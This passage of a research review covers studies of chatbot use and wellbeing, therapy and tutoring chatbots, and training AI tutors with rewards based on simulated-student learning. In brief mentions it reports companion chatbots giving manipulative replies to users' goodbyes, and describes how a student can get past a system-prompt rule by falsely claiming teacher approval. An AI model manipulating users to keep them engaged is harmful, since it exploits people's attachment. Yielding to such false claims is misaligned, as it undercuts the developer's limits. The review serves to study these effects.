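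This resembles the loss of skill that trials have measured with tests, but feeling capable is not the same as performing well without AI. People who said they had handed a skill to AI, or had lost one, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, people could lose a good deal of skill without feeling less capable, and their ratings would understate the loss.

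The decline could also have ordinary explanations. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less capable. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the decline, and the study had no comparison group of non-users.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from the finding that heavy use looks harmless. It also wrote its own questions instead of using established scales. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports two outside researchers' comments to Al Jazeera. Jon-Patrick Allem, who studies public health at Rutgers University, said it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures" and doubted that the sample represented other people. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest but said the results matched his own observations. Only 28 percent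 of the first group answered the second survey, and people who had already given up Claude because it was bad for them would not have been in either survey.

However, Faisal also mentions a Harvard-led study from January 2026, in which daily AI users were 30 percent more likely to experience moderate depression than people who used AI less. This finding is also a correlation, and it need not conflict with the earlier one, which compares Claude users with each other.

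### Companions and what people tell them

Few of the people in these studies were using an app designed to be a friend. In a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues studied people who turn to chatbots for companionship. Because people may not describe their chats accurately, the researchers used language models to identify the topics in users' chat histories, then compared these with users' ratings of their own wellbeing. According to the summary *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, users who chatted more often, shared more personal information or had fewer human relationships rated their wellbeing lower.

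People who confide in a chatbot tend to feel worse, even though confiding in another person often deepens a friendship. One possible explanation is that people get too little back when they confide in a chatbot. Another is that people in trouble have more to confide. Kirk and colleagues' trial provides some evidence on this, because the warm versions also made people more comfortable sharing personal information, with no detectable effect on emotional health. However, the increase in comfort was only 2.5 points, so the trial does not rule out harm from telling a companion everything for a year.

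Some of the same researchers have since followed companion users over time. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper, whose title states that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". This suggests that the harm comes from spending less time with other people. The same hours with a companion might do no harm to someone who sees friends as often as before.

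There is also evidence that companions help. Julian De Freitas, whose team documented the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, is also the first author of the 2026 paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Kirk and colleagues cite other research linking AI companions to better mood and fewer suicidal thoughts. These findings are compatible with the surveys, because a chat can relieve loneliness for an evening even if regular chats leave less time for friends over the year.

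Anthropic interviewed 578 people about relationships, and many said chatbots helped them deal with other people. According to 虎嗅网, 10 percent used AI to work through feelings or understand someone else, and 8 percent used it to prepare for conversations. Seven percent had begun asking AI for help instead of people, and 5 percent said AI had caused friction or distance. Almost half said AI had changed nothing, and average ratings of relationships did not change significantly over six months.

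### Chatbots built as treatment

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can improve wellbeing comes from trials of chatbots designed for that purpose. *The Digital Mirror* and other reviews describe a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a generative chatbot built to treat mental health problems. The 210 adults in the trial had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some had access to Therabot for a month, and the others went on a waiting list.

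Symptoms fell in the Therabot group, and engagement was high. The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* reports that weight concerns were still reduced relative to the waiting list at eight weeks. A company watching only the logs would have seen people spending a lot of time talking to a chatbot about their distress, a pattern that went with lower wellbeing in a survey of companion users but with improving symptoms in this group.

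Random assignment makes it likely that access to Therabot caused the improvement, but it does not show that more use caused more improvement. People who are getting better may be more willing to continue treatment, just as people who are getting lonelier may talk more to ChatGPT. To find out whether more use helps, a trial would have to assign people different amounts of treatment.

The waiting list is also easy to beat, because people on it get no attention and know they are waiting. The trial therefore shows that Therabot is better than nothing for these patients, which matters where treatment is scarce, but it doesn't show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist or better than ChatGPT. The eating-disorder review calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with another active treatment.

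Older therapy chatbots have been studied for longer. Many use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds that depressive symptoms consistently fell in the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed. In the first randomised trial, students used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks, while a control group received only information. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, with a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Woebot user ended up less depressed than about 67 percent of the control group. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

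People can benefit from a chatbot without using it much. The breakup chatbot described earlier reduced distress with a single session. If a treatment works, some patients will stop because they no longer need it. A company that judged a therapy chatbot by how many users came back in the sixth month would count those recovered patients as lost users.

These results may not carry over to ordinary assistants. Therabot's users had symptoms to reduce, and its developers designed it around a treatment. Kirk and colleagues' participants came from the general population and talked about their feelings to a model with no treatment plan. These differences may explain why only Therabot's users improved.

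### Do lonely people simply use chatbots more?

Loneliness may cause people to chat more, which could explain the correlations. Fang and colleagues' adjustment for people's starting loneliness helps, but it doesn't rule this out. Suppose two people both begin the month at 2.2 on the four-point loneliness scale. One goes through a divorce in the second week. She finishes at 2.8 and, because she is alone in the evenings, averages ten minutes a day with the chatbot. The other finishes at 2.2 and averages five. Because they started with the same score, the adjusted comparison associates five extra minutes a day with 0.6 points more loneliness, even though the chatbot caused none of the increase.

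Researchers can avoid this in an experiment by deciding who stops using AI. Zhao and colleagues did so in the summer of 2026 with 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half agreed to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Taking chatbots away should make people lonelier if chatbots relieve loneliness, but should make no difference if lonely people just use chatbots more and the chatbots don't affect them.

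People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. So at least for these people, access to AI was adding slightly to their loneliness. Lonely people may still use chatbots more, and loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other.

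The result is surprising because few of these people used AI for company. About 84 percent used it most often for productivity, and only about 3 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they had asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking AI. The cook who needs 7/12 of a cup can get the arithmetic from a chatbot, but he might otherwise have called his sister. Neither a task score nor a test of his fractions would show that he didn't call her, though he may be glad he didn't have to. When Zhao and colleagues asked the people who had given up AI about their social lives, about 42 percent described an improvement, another 42 percent little or no change, and 9 percent a worse or mixed experience.

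The effect is about half the size that researchers conventionally call small. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or on broader measures of wellbeing. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who agree to give up AI for $40 a week may expect to feel better without it. More people also dropped out of the control group, where 74 percent completed the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 86 percent of those who gave up AI. The researchers adjusted for this statistically and got similar results, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the people who left.

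Another result bears on Anthropic's survey. Two weeks after the break, the people who had given up AI felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent than the control group. This result, from a randomised trial, fits the idea that regular use of AI makes people feel less capable. But the difference was not there when the break ended, and only 442 people answered the later survey, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

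### Which signals predict harm, and for whom

A company that wanted to protect its users' wellbeing would have to decide what to watch.

| Signal | Relation to wellbeing | Can a company see it in its logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a general assistant | Inconsistent: worse in Fang and colleagues' trial, no relation on Claude's main app, slightly better for Claude Code | Yes |
| Frequent, personal chats with a companion | Worse, but only as a correlation | Yes, if it analyses what people write |
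| Sadness at parting and wanting more companionship | Rose with warm models, with no detectable change in health after a month | Mostly not |
| Deliberate use | Better, but only as a correlation | No, it has to ask |
| Use of a therapy chatbot by people with symptoms | Symptoms fell compared with a waiting list | It can see the use but not the symptoms |

Time spent using AI is the easiest signal to collect but among the least useful. Zhao and colleagues' trial also suggests this, since people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from giving it up. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, and minutes per day would not show this. A large increase in one person's use might still be a warning sign, but these studies mostly compared people with each other.

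Why people use conversational AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. An hour spent on a program or on exercises for depression is probably good for the user, or at least harmless. An hour the user would otherwise have spent with friends is more concerning, especially if they have few friends. Logs record how the user spent the hour, but not what they would have done otherwise.

Some groups seem more at risk than others. In exploratory findings from Fang and colleagues' trial, people who tend to become strongly attached to others ended up lonelier, and people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. In Anthropic's survey, young adults had the largest fall in capability and were also the least deliberate users, averaging 3.54 out of 5 for intentionality, compared with 4.50 among people aged 65 and over. Anthropic suggests that older people fit AI into working habits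 they already have. If that is right, students whose habits are still forming have more reason to be careful than older people do.

These results are all averages, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users and reports of mental health crises. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would have about an 82 percent chance of including no such case. At that rate, 10,000 people would be seriously harmed among 100 million users.

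## Prompts and limits that make a chatbot teach

A developer can make a chatbot teach without retraining it. In the Turkish school trial, GPT Tutor ran on the same model as GPT Base, and a longer system prompt was enough to avoid nearly all of the loss in exam scores. Developers can also change the software around a model, for example by locking the chat window until the student has submitted an attempt. A school or a small company can therefore adapt a model that someone else owns.

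| Change | What the developer does | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hints first | Instructs the model to ask what the student has tried and to start with small hints | Students can plead until the model gives in |
| Supplied solutions and mistakes | Puts the correct answer, the steps and the usual errors in the prompt | Someone has to write them for every problem |
| Required attempt | Blocks help until the student has entered an answer | Students can type anything to get past the block |
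| Limits on requests | Adds a delay or caps the number of requests | A beginner who is completely stuck just waits |
| Separate study mode | Puts teaching instructions behind a switch | Students have to turn it on |

A student can get around a rule in a system prompt more easily than a rule built into the software. The model generates each reply from a single text containing both the developer's instructions and the student's messages, so a student who writes that her teacher has approved giving her the answer may get it. Her messages would have no effect on a button that the software has locked.

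OpenAI launched study mode, a setting in which ChatGPT guides students through problems, in 2025. It relied only on instructions to the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, this let the company learn quickly from students' feedback but led to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". OpenAI planned to train its main models to guide students this way later.

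### One fraction problem, answered and scaffolded

Suppose the student from the first example types "What is 5/8 − 1/6?" An ordinary chatbot replies that 5/8 − 1/6 = 15/24 − 4/24 = 11/24. She copies that down and goes on to the next problem.

A chatbot with a tutoring prompt asks the student how she started on 5/8 − 1/6. She says she got 4/2, because 5 − 1 is 4 and 8 − 6 is 2. Her teacher listed this mistake in the prompt, along with a way to expose it, so the chatbot asks whether she could start with 5/8, take something away and end up with 2. She sees that she couldn't. The chatbot then asks for a number that both 8 and 6 divide into. She suggests 24, rewrites both fractions in 24ths herself and gets 11/24.

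Her worksheet looks the same after either conversation. The second took several more messages, but she found the common denominator and did the conversion, both steps she will need at the board.

Supplying the solution matters less than it did for GPT Base, because current models rarely fail at school arithmetic. A list of common mistakes still helps the model spot them in the student's work. The prompt also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions and show a beginner a worked example.

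### OpenAI's trial of study mode

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a randomised trial with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated overviews switched off. Two other groups had slightly different versions of study mode, which OpenAI balanced across the two subjects. The study sessions before each exam nominally lasted 40 minutes.

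In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15 percent higher than the control group in relative terms. If the control group had averaged 60 points, students with study mode would have averaged about 69. Each version also outperformed the control group when compared with it separately. In neuroscience, students with study mode also scored higher, but OpenAI could not distinguish the difference from no effect. Some students had trouble getting started with study mode or ran into technical faults, which affected how long they studied.

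These figures come from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone who had access to study mode with everyone who did not, regardless of how much they used it. This comparison is useful to a university deciding whether to buy the tool, since some of its students would ignore it too. But it can understate the tool's effect on people who use it. If half of the students had ignored study mode and gained nothing, an average gain of 15 percent would mean a gain of about 30 percent for the rest. OpenAI doesn't report how many students ignored it.

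The trial doesn't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. Any chatbot that can explain supply and demand on request might have raised the microeconomics scores. Students at Middlebury College did better with an ordinary account than without AI, at least at first. The trial in the analytics courses is better evidence that teaching instructions themselves make a difference, because it gave two groups the same model with different prompts, and the guided group did better on the exam.

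### Who decides when help comes

Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish trial, joined Stefanos Poulidis to test a limit on when students can get help. Poulidis describes their app in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. More than 200 chess club members trained on it for 12 weeks alongside their usual coaching, playing against an engine set to their level. At critical positions, the app alerted them that there was a best move but didn't show it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered.

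The researchers randomly gave some of the students a button that revealed the best move at any time. Students without the button improved by 64 percent during the programme, compared with 30 percent for students who had it, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap persisted in follow-up tests weeks later. Few trials of AI help have included such tests.

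Both percentages are gains over the students' starting level, and all the students had coaches. Students with the button might therefore have made their 30 percent gain at their clubs without the app.

Students used the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game, or once every three or four moves, by the twelfth. They knew this was a bad idea. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Another said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." Students who had spent more time on chess before the programme lost less from having the button, but they still lost something. Strong players overused it as much as beginners did.

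As in the Turkish trial, the extra help improved results during practice, although students without the button eventually caught up in the training games. Students with the button also played 24 percent fewer games, and many said that pressing it made the games less satisfying. The version without the button led to both more play and more learning, so a company that judged the versions by games played would have chosen that version. If it had judged them by wins in the early weeks, or by clicks on the button, it would have chosen the version with the button.

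Less practice probably explains only part of the gap. If gains rose in proportion to games played, playing 24 percent fewer games would have cut a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent. The researchers found that the loss came mainly from requests at positions that were hard for the student but within reach. Requests at trivial or hopeless positions did little harm. This finding is less certain than the main result because the students chose when to make requests.

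The trial changed two things at once. Only students with the button could control when help came, and only they could see the solution before moving. A button that just repeated the alert or gave a small hint might have done no harm. All students saw the moves they had missed after they had tried, so the trial isn't evidence against showing solutions. The results are consistent with requiring an attempt first, though the researchers didn't test that rule separately.

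INSEAD Knowledge recommends that designers limit AI help on problems that are hard but within reach and allow it freely elsewhere, whereas Knowledge at Wharton suggests giving help only on such problems. They can both be right if the first means solutions and the second means hints, since a hint, unlike a solution, leaves the student part of the problem to work out.

Knowledge at Wharton also suggests a 30-second wait before each hint or a cap on requests per session. A logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives this some support. People asked a simulated AI for help more often when the penalty for each request was smaller, so adding a small penalty should reduce requests. People who asked for help also did worse once the help was removed, but they may have asked because they were already struggling, so the experiment doesn't show that a delay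 would have made them learn more.

### A delay that did not help

Delaying access to an AI tutor can also hinder learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, predicted that students would learn more if they had to read first before using a tutor. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second group could also use a tutor for the whole session, which was based on GPT-4 and could look up passages in the text. A third group had to read for ten minutes before the tutor appeared. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor and earned 25 cents per correct answer.

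Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, which could easily be chance. The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 standard deviations, and a gap that large would occur about 7 percent of the time if the delay made no difference. So the experiment gives moderate evidence that the delay lowered scores.

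The chat records offer a possible explanation. Students with free access still did the reading themselves. They read for almost six minutes on average before their first question, then asked more as they went along. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these students had been saving up points of confusion, and that earlier answers would have helped them follow the rest of the chapter.

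This result conflicts with the chess trial less than it seems to. The Berlin students hadn't seen the test questions, so the tutor had no answers to give away. It could explain the chapter, but the students still had to understand and remember it. They also couldn't finish early or open any other website. A student with a worksheet due tomorrow can ask for the exact answers she has to hand in and stop as soon as she has them.

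A ten-minute wait is also a crude rule, because it blocks both requests to explain an unfamiliar word and requests to summarize the whole chapter. Students said that someone should read for about 16 minutes on average before turning to the tutor, which is longer than the rule required. The group that had to wait was just as confident about its test scores as the group with free access.

Free access may not suit everyone. In exploratory comparisons, the tutor helped students who said they rarely put off important work, but had no clear benefit for procrastinators or for people who cared a lot about avoiding boredom. These subgroups were small, and Fischer and colleagues call the comparisons only suggestive.

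### Help that follows a mistake

Eedi, a British platform for school maths, builds in the required attempt by giving students help only after a wrong answer. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Eedi and Google's LearnLM team tested three kinds of help on 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. They assigned 91 students to receive short pre-written hints. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human working alone or LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for teaching.

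LearnLM was instructed to ask questions that would help students find their own mistakes, and not to reveal the answer. Its prompt also contained the problem, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Eedi could supply the explanation because its questions are multiple choice and it has identified the misconception that leads to each wrong option. A human tutor checked every message and could change it before the student saw it.

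| What students got right after the help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any remaining question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row comes closest to testing learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM scored 5.5 percentage points higher than human tutors, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 percent. They were almost certain LearnLM was better than a pre-written hint.

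The rows also show that a score taken right after help can overstate how much a tutor helps students learn. LearnLM's students were almost 28 points ahead of the hint group when they retried a question they had just discussed, but only 10 points ahead on the next topic. For human tutors, the lead shrank from about 26 points to 4.5.

LearnLM made only five factual errors in 3,617 draft messages, and the tutors approved about three quarters of its drafts with no more than a character or two changed. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience, which led them to change about one draft in nine. One tutor described students who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM proposed to "dig a little deeper". Tutors changed other drafts to make them sound friendlier or less fake, sometimes by removing emojis.

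These edits make the trial a poor guide to what LearnLM would do alone. Without supervision, it might have bored more students into giving up. The trial also can't show how much the extra training contributed, because no group talked to ordinary Gemini with the same prompt. Since students switched between human tutors and LearnLM from one chat to the next, the trial doesn't show how a year with either would affect them.

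The same paper cites a 2025 physics trial by Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, whose title reports that AI tutoring "outperforms in-class active learning". That is a demanding comparison because students in active physics classes had already learned more than students at good lectures. But the trial tested a specially designed tutor, so it provides little evidence about what students would learn from a general chatbot that gives answers.

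*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, counted 52 studies in November that could support claims about cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and the review warns against applying the findings broadly across the country.

### Whether students choose to be taught

Researchers chose each student's tutor in these trials, but students elsewhere choose for themselves, and many already have a favourite. Ivo Visak said on an e-Governance Academy podcast that Tallinn University research had found about 85 percent of Estonian high-school students using chatbots every week, in data from as early as 2024. Visak runs AI Leap, a three-year national pilot that Estonia started in September 2025. About 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers take part, according to GovInsider's *Estonia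 exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, and the state and private companies split the cost.

An Irish parliamentary committee heard that AI Leap gives Estonian students an app, ITI, that does not provide direct answers (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). Students have not been enthusiastic. In ratings from 182 students who had used ITI, average satisfaction was 3.07 out of 5, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of OpenAI's report on its work with governments. OpenAI published the report in November 2026 and announced it in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*.

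The app's net promoter score among 182 students was −27.5. Companies calculate this score by asking people how likely they are to recommend a product, from 0 to 10, and subtracting the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. Here, 50 more students answered 0 to 6 than answered 9 or 10.

Teachers in the programme got premium accounts for AI tools, and most seem to have found them useful. In a survey of 828 teachers, 794 had used AI for work, and those who estimated the time it saved reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that weekly use among teachers more than doubled between December 2025 and March 2026. Teachers who need a worksheet by Monday want the tool to make it for them. Students often want the same for their homework, but ITI is designed not to do it for them.

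The ratings don't show that ITI fails to teach. The 182 students are less than 1% of those in the programme, and they may have been rating a slow or clumsy first version as much as its questions. OpenAI's report contains no results on learning yet. OpenAI warns that account activations, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers can't veto. This position is sensible, but it is also convenient for a supplier with poor satisfaction scores.

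Better evidence should come from a randomised trial that the University of Tartu is running with Stanford and OpenAI. Apolitical says the trial combines standardised tests with students' chat logs and tracks their motivation and persistence. In March 2026, OpenAI described plans to study nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months, using measures of learning over time that it is developing.

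The critical essay *Another death in the AI-in-education family* reports that OpenAI has removed study mode from the menu in ordinary ChatGPT. According to the essay, OpenAI's press team said people could still turn it on by typing a slash in the message box, which seemed to work on the website but not in the mobile app. Few students will find it by accident. OpenAI hasn't published how many people used study mode when it was easier to find, so its removal doesn't prove that students disliked it.

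### Are these measures only band-aids?

Liu and colleagues expect measures like these to help only "at the margins". They call time limits and chatbots that teach through questions "band-aids", because AI "offers a temptation to offload at scale". In their second fractions experiment, most participants with the assistant used it mainly for answers, and only 27 percent used it mainly for hints or clarification. In the analytics courses, students preferred the guided chatbot but used the standard one more.

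Buying a chatbot that teaches by asking questions doesn't give a university control over the free chatbots students already use. Watkins makes this point in *OpenAI's Education Pitch Has a Free Version Problem*, after attending an OpenAI summit for university leaders.

The chess trial suggests that removing an answer button from the screen where people practise helps even when they can find answers elsewhere. Chess engines have been free and much stronger than any human for years, so a student without the button could have opened one on a phone for the best move. If many did, it wasn't enough to close the gap. But these students had joined a programme to get better at chess, and copying an engine's moves would have gained them little. Students get marks for homework whether or not they did it themselves, so they have more reason to look for a chatbot that will do it.

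Liu and colleagues also didn't test any of the measures they doubt, and they call it an open question whether a chatbot that asks questions could avoid the harm. Their prediction about band-aids is reasonable, but so far it rests on what people do when nothing limits their access to the answer.

Telling students how to use AI might reduce the temptation, although the chess players understood the risk and still pressed the button. The think tank ThinkYoung surveyed 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries in spring 2026. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* reports that 79 percent had used AI for homework and 47 percent had received guidance on using it. Among students without guidance from a teacher, 36 percent had AI do assignments for them, compared with 18 percent of those with guidance. Teachers who give guidance may also set better homework or watch their students more closely, so the guidance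 may not account for the whole difference.

How strict a teaching mode should be depends on how often people are willing to use it. In the fractions example, each hint added 0.04 to the student's chance of solving a problem alone, which started at 0.4. If she finds a strict study mode tiresome and uses it for only 3 of her 10 problems, taking answers for the rest, she ends up at 0.52. A looser mode might give bigger hints that add only 0.02 each, but if she uses it for 8 of the 10 problems, she reaches 0.56. LearnLM's supervisors made a similar trade when they cut a line of questioning short to keep a student in the conversation.

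A chatbot could also detect when to teach, which would remove the need for a switch. *Another death in the AI-in-education family* reports that James Donovan, who leads OpenAI's research on learning, said ChatGPT now detects when students are trying to study and holds back answers. The author is sceptical, and OpenAI has not published a test of how often the detection is right. ChatGPT would have to distinguish a student from a cook when both type "What is 5/8 − 1/6?", and a student who only wants to finish her worksheet can falsely say she needs the answer for a recipe.

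## Training a tutor on what the student can do afterwards

Developers can also retrain a model to teach. The fractions example suggests rewarding the model for the problems the student later solves alone, but the data for that reward is hard to collect. Reinforcement learning requires thousands of conversations, each followed by a test, and new ones whenever the tutor changes. Few schools would agree to that, so researchers mostly use simulated students.

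Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) describe a well-developed version of this method in *The Assistance Dilemma*. They built their tutors, called Eduardo, from open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. A typical training run uses about 25,600 conversations and takes 10 to 12 hours.

### One lesson, from pre-test to reward

The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that gets many of the maths problems wrong. The researchers don't ask it to act confused, because they want its mistakes to be real. They also never train it, so it can't become easier to teach as the tutor changes.

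Each lesson uses two problems that need the same method. For example, one asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and the other asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The lesson has four steps:

1. Before any conversation, the student tries the second problem 16 times. The researchers store the share of correct answers and never show it to the tutor.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the first problem. The tutor can send up to 11 messages and has to work out the answer itself.
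3. The student tries the second problem another 16 times. It can see its own messages from the lesson, but the software has replaced each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden".
4. The tutor receives one reward for the whole conversation, based on how much the student improved.

The reward starts from the *normalised learning gain*, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

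$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

If the student solves the problem 40 percent of the time before the lesson and 70 percent afterwards, the gain is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A student who goes from 80 to 90 percent also has a gain of 0.5, although the plain difference is a third as large. If the student gets worse, the researchers use the plain difference, so a fall from 40 to 30 percent counts as −0.1.

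They then reduce the reward for a positive gain if the tutor's messages run over 150 tokens (words or parts of words) or if it reasons privately for more than 512 tokens per message. If every message were 300 tokens long, the gain of 0.5 would earn a reward of only 0.25. If another language model, acting as judge, finds that the tutor made a mathematical error or gave away the solution, the reward is −0.2 however much the student improved.

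Training compares 16 conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely, without giving feedback on individual messages. It can therefore reinforce a useful question even if the benefit appears several messages later, but it reinforces a poor message in a good conversation just as much.

### Why a good test was not enough

Macina and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that favours teaching. The test must use a new problem, so that the student can't just repeat an answer. The tutor's words must be hidden during the test. And the reward must penalise the tutor for giving away the solution.

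When the tutor's words are hidden during the test, the student can reread only what it wrote itself in the lesson. Suppose the lesson is about 5/8 − 1/6 and the test asks for 7/10 − 1/4. If the tutor writes out the whole solution and the student replies "Okay, thanks", that reply is all the student has from the lesson. If the student has written that 8 and 6 both divide into 24, it can reread that step and try the same thing with 10 and 4.

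To test whether the penalty is needed alongside the other two conditions, the researchers trained versions of the smallest tutor with one condition removed.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter tutor | Gain on the new problem | Conversations in which it gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% |
| No penalty for errors or giving away the solution | 0.23 | 61% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |
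| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% |

Without the penalty, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, and the student gained almost as much. The new test no longer rewarded giving answers but didn't penalise it either, so training didn't push the model to drop its existing habit. In the fractions example, counting later problems was enough to favour hints, because hints taught more than answers. This simulated student learned about the same either way, so hints and answers earned about the same reward.

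The version in the last row often used up its space on private reasoning, and 27 percent of its messages reached the student empty. Its results look better than they are because an empty message can't give anything away. The researchers also trained each version only once, so small differences between the rows could be chance.

### What the trained tutors did

The main comparisons are with the same models before training, an earlier open tutor called TutorRL, and commercial models from Google and Anthropic.

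| Tutor | Gain on the new problem | Gave away the solution | Rated above a human tutor's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 0.22 | 9% | 82% |
| Eduardo-27B, the same model after training | 0.29 | 9% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 0.19 | 98% | 70% |
| Eduardo-14B, the same model after training | 0.21 | 32% | 71% |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.13 | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 5% | 75% |

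The largest tutor clearly got better at raising the score of the simulated student it was trained with. This is a modest achievement because even tutors that gave away most solutions produced gains of 0.13 or 0.14. Much of the improvement evidently came from the student's own attempts during the conversation. Macina and colleagues call the simulated student's gain a weak measure for ranking tutors and base their claims about teaching on other tests.

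Those tests have problems too. For the last column, a scoring model compared each tutor's message with one that a crowd worker playing a tutor had written at the same point in MathDial, a collection of maths tutoring dialogues. Beating crowd workers is less impressive than beating experienced teachers. On a second collection, from the Eedi platform, training lowered the largest model's result from 84 to 82 percent.

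The scoring model may be unreliable. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such models with experienced teachers on 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues. This one agreed with the teachers 50.7 percent of the time, which is close to chance. But *PEARL* tested it on whole dialogues, and it may do better on the single messages that Macina and colleagues gave it.

A third test used a different simulated student and a different judge. With an ordinary prompt, Eduardo-27B scored highest for scaffolding and for avoiding too much help. When the prompt also contained the marking criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 matched Eduardo-27B on scaffolding and scored higher for avoiding too much help (0.97 against 0.86) and for demanding careful reasoning (0.92 against 0.67). A developer with access to a large commercial model might therefore get more from a detailed prompt than from training a smaller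 model. But Eduardo-27B doesn't need the detailed prompt, and with the ordinary one the other models used 2.4 to 6.2 times as many reasoning tokens, so students should wait less for Eduardo-27B's replies. Training did not change its accuracy at solving problems.

In one conversation, a student had to decide which of two sequences was arithmetic: Katie's, which added 2 each time, or Tom's, which doubled. The untrained model explained the difference and told the student to tick B, whereas Eduardo asked what the key difference was and the student explained it. Across 100 test scenarios, the share of the tutor's moves that asked the student to justify something rose from 9 to 22 percent, and the share that were explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 percent. The penalty discouraged giving things away, but no part of the reward was specifically for requesting justifications.

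Training also made the tutor stop setting independent work entirely. Practising alone helps a student over many problems, but this reward stops at a test after one problem, so time spent on independent work never raises the reward. A test after the conversation extends what the reward measures by only one problem, while a teacher withdraws help over weeks.

### Setting a price on the answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) introduce TutorRL in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. A simulated student retries the same problem with the whole conversation in view. The tutor's reward is the share of the student's attempts that succeed, minus a penalty λ if judges find that the tutor gave away the answer or taught badly.

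Suppose that telling the student the answer leads to 95 percent success and giving hints leads to 60 percent. A penalty of 0.2 for telling reduces its score to 0.75, which is still above the 0.60 for hints, while a penalty of 0.5 reduces it to 0.45. The penalty has to be larger than the difference in success, which varies from problem to problem, so the developer has to find a value that works reasonably well overall.

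| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success | Gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

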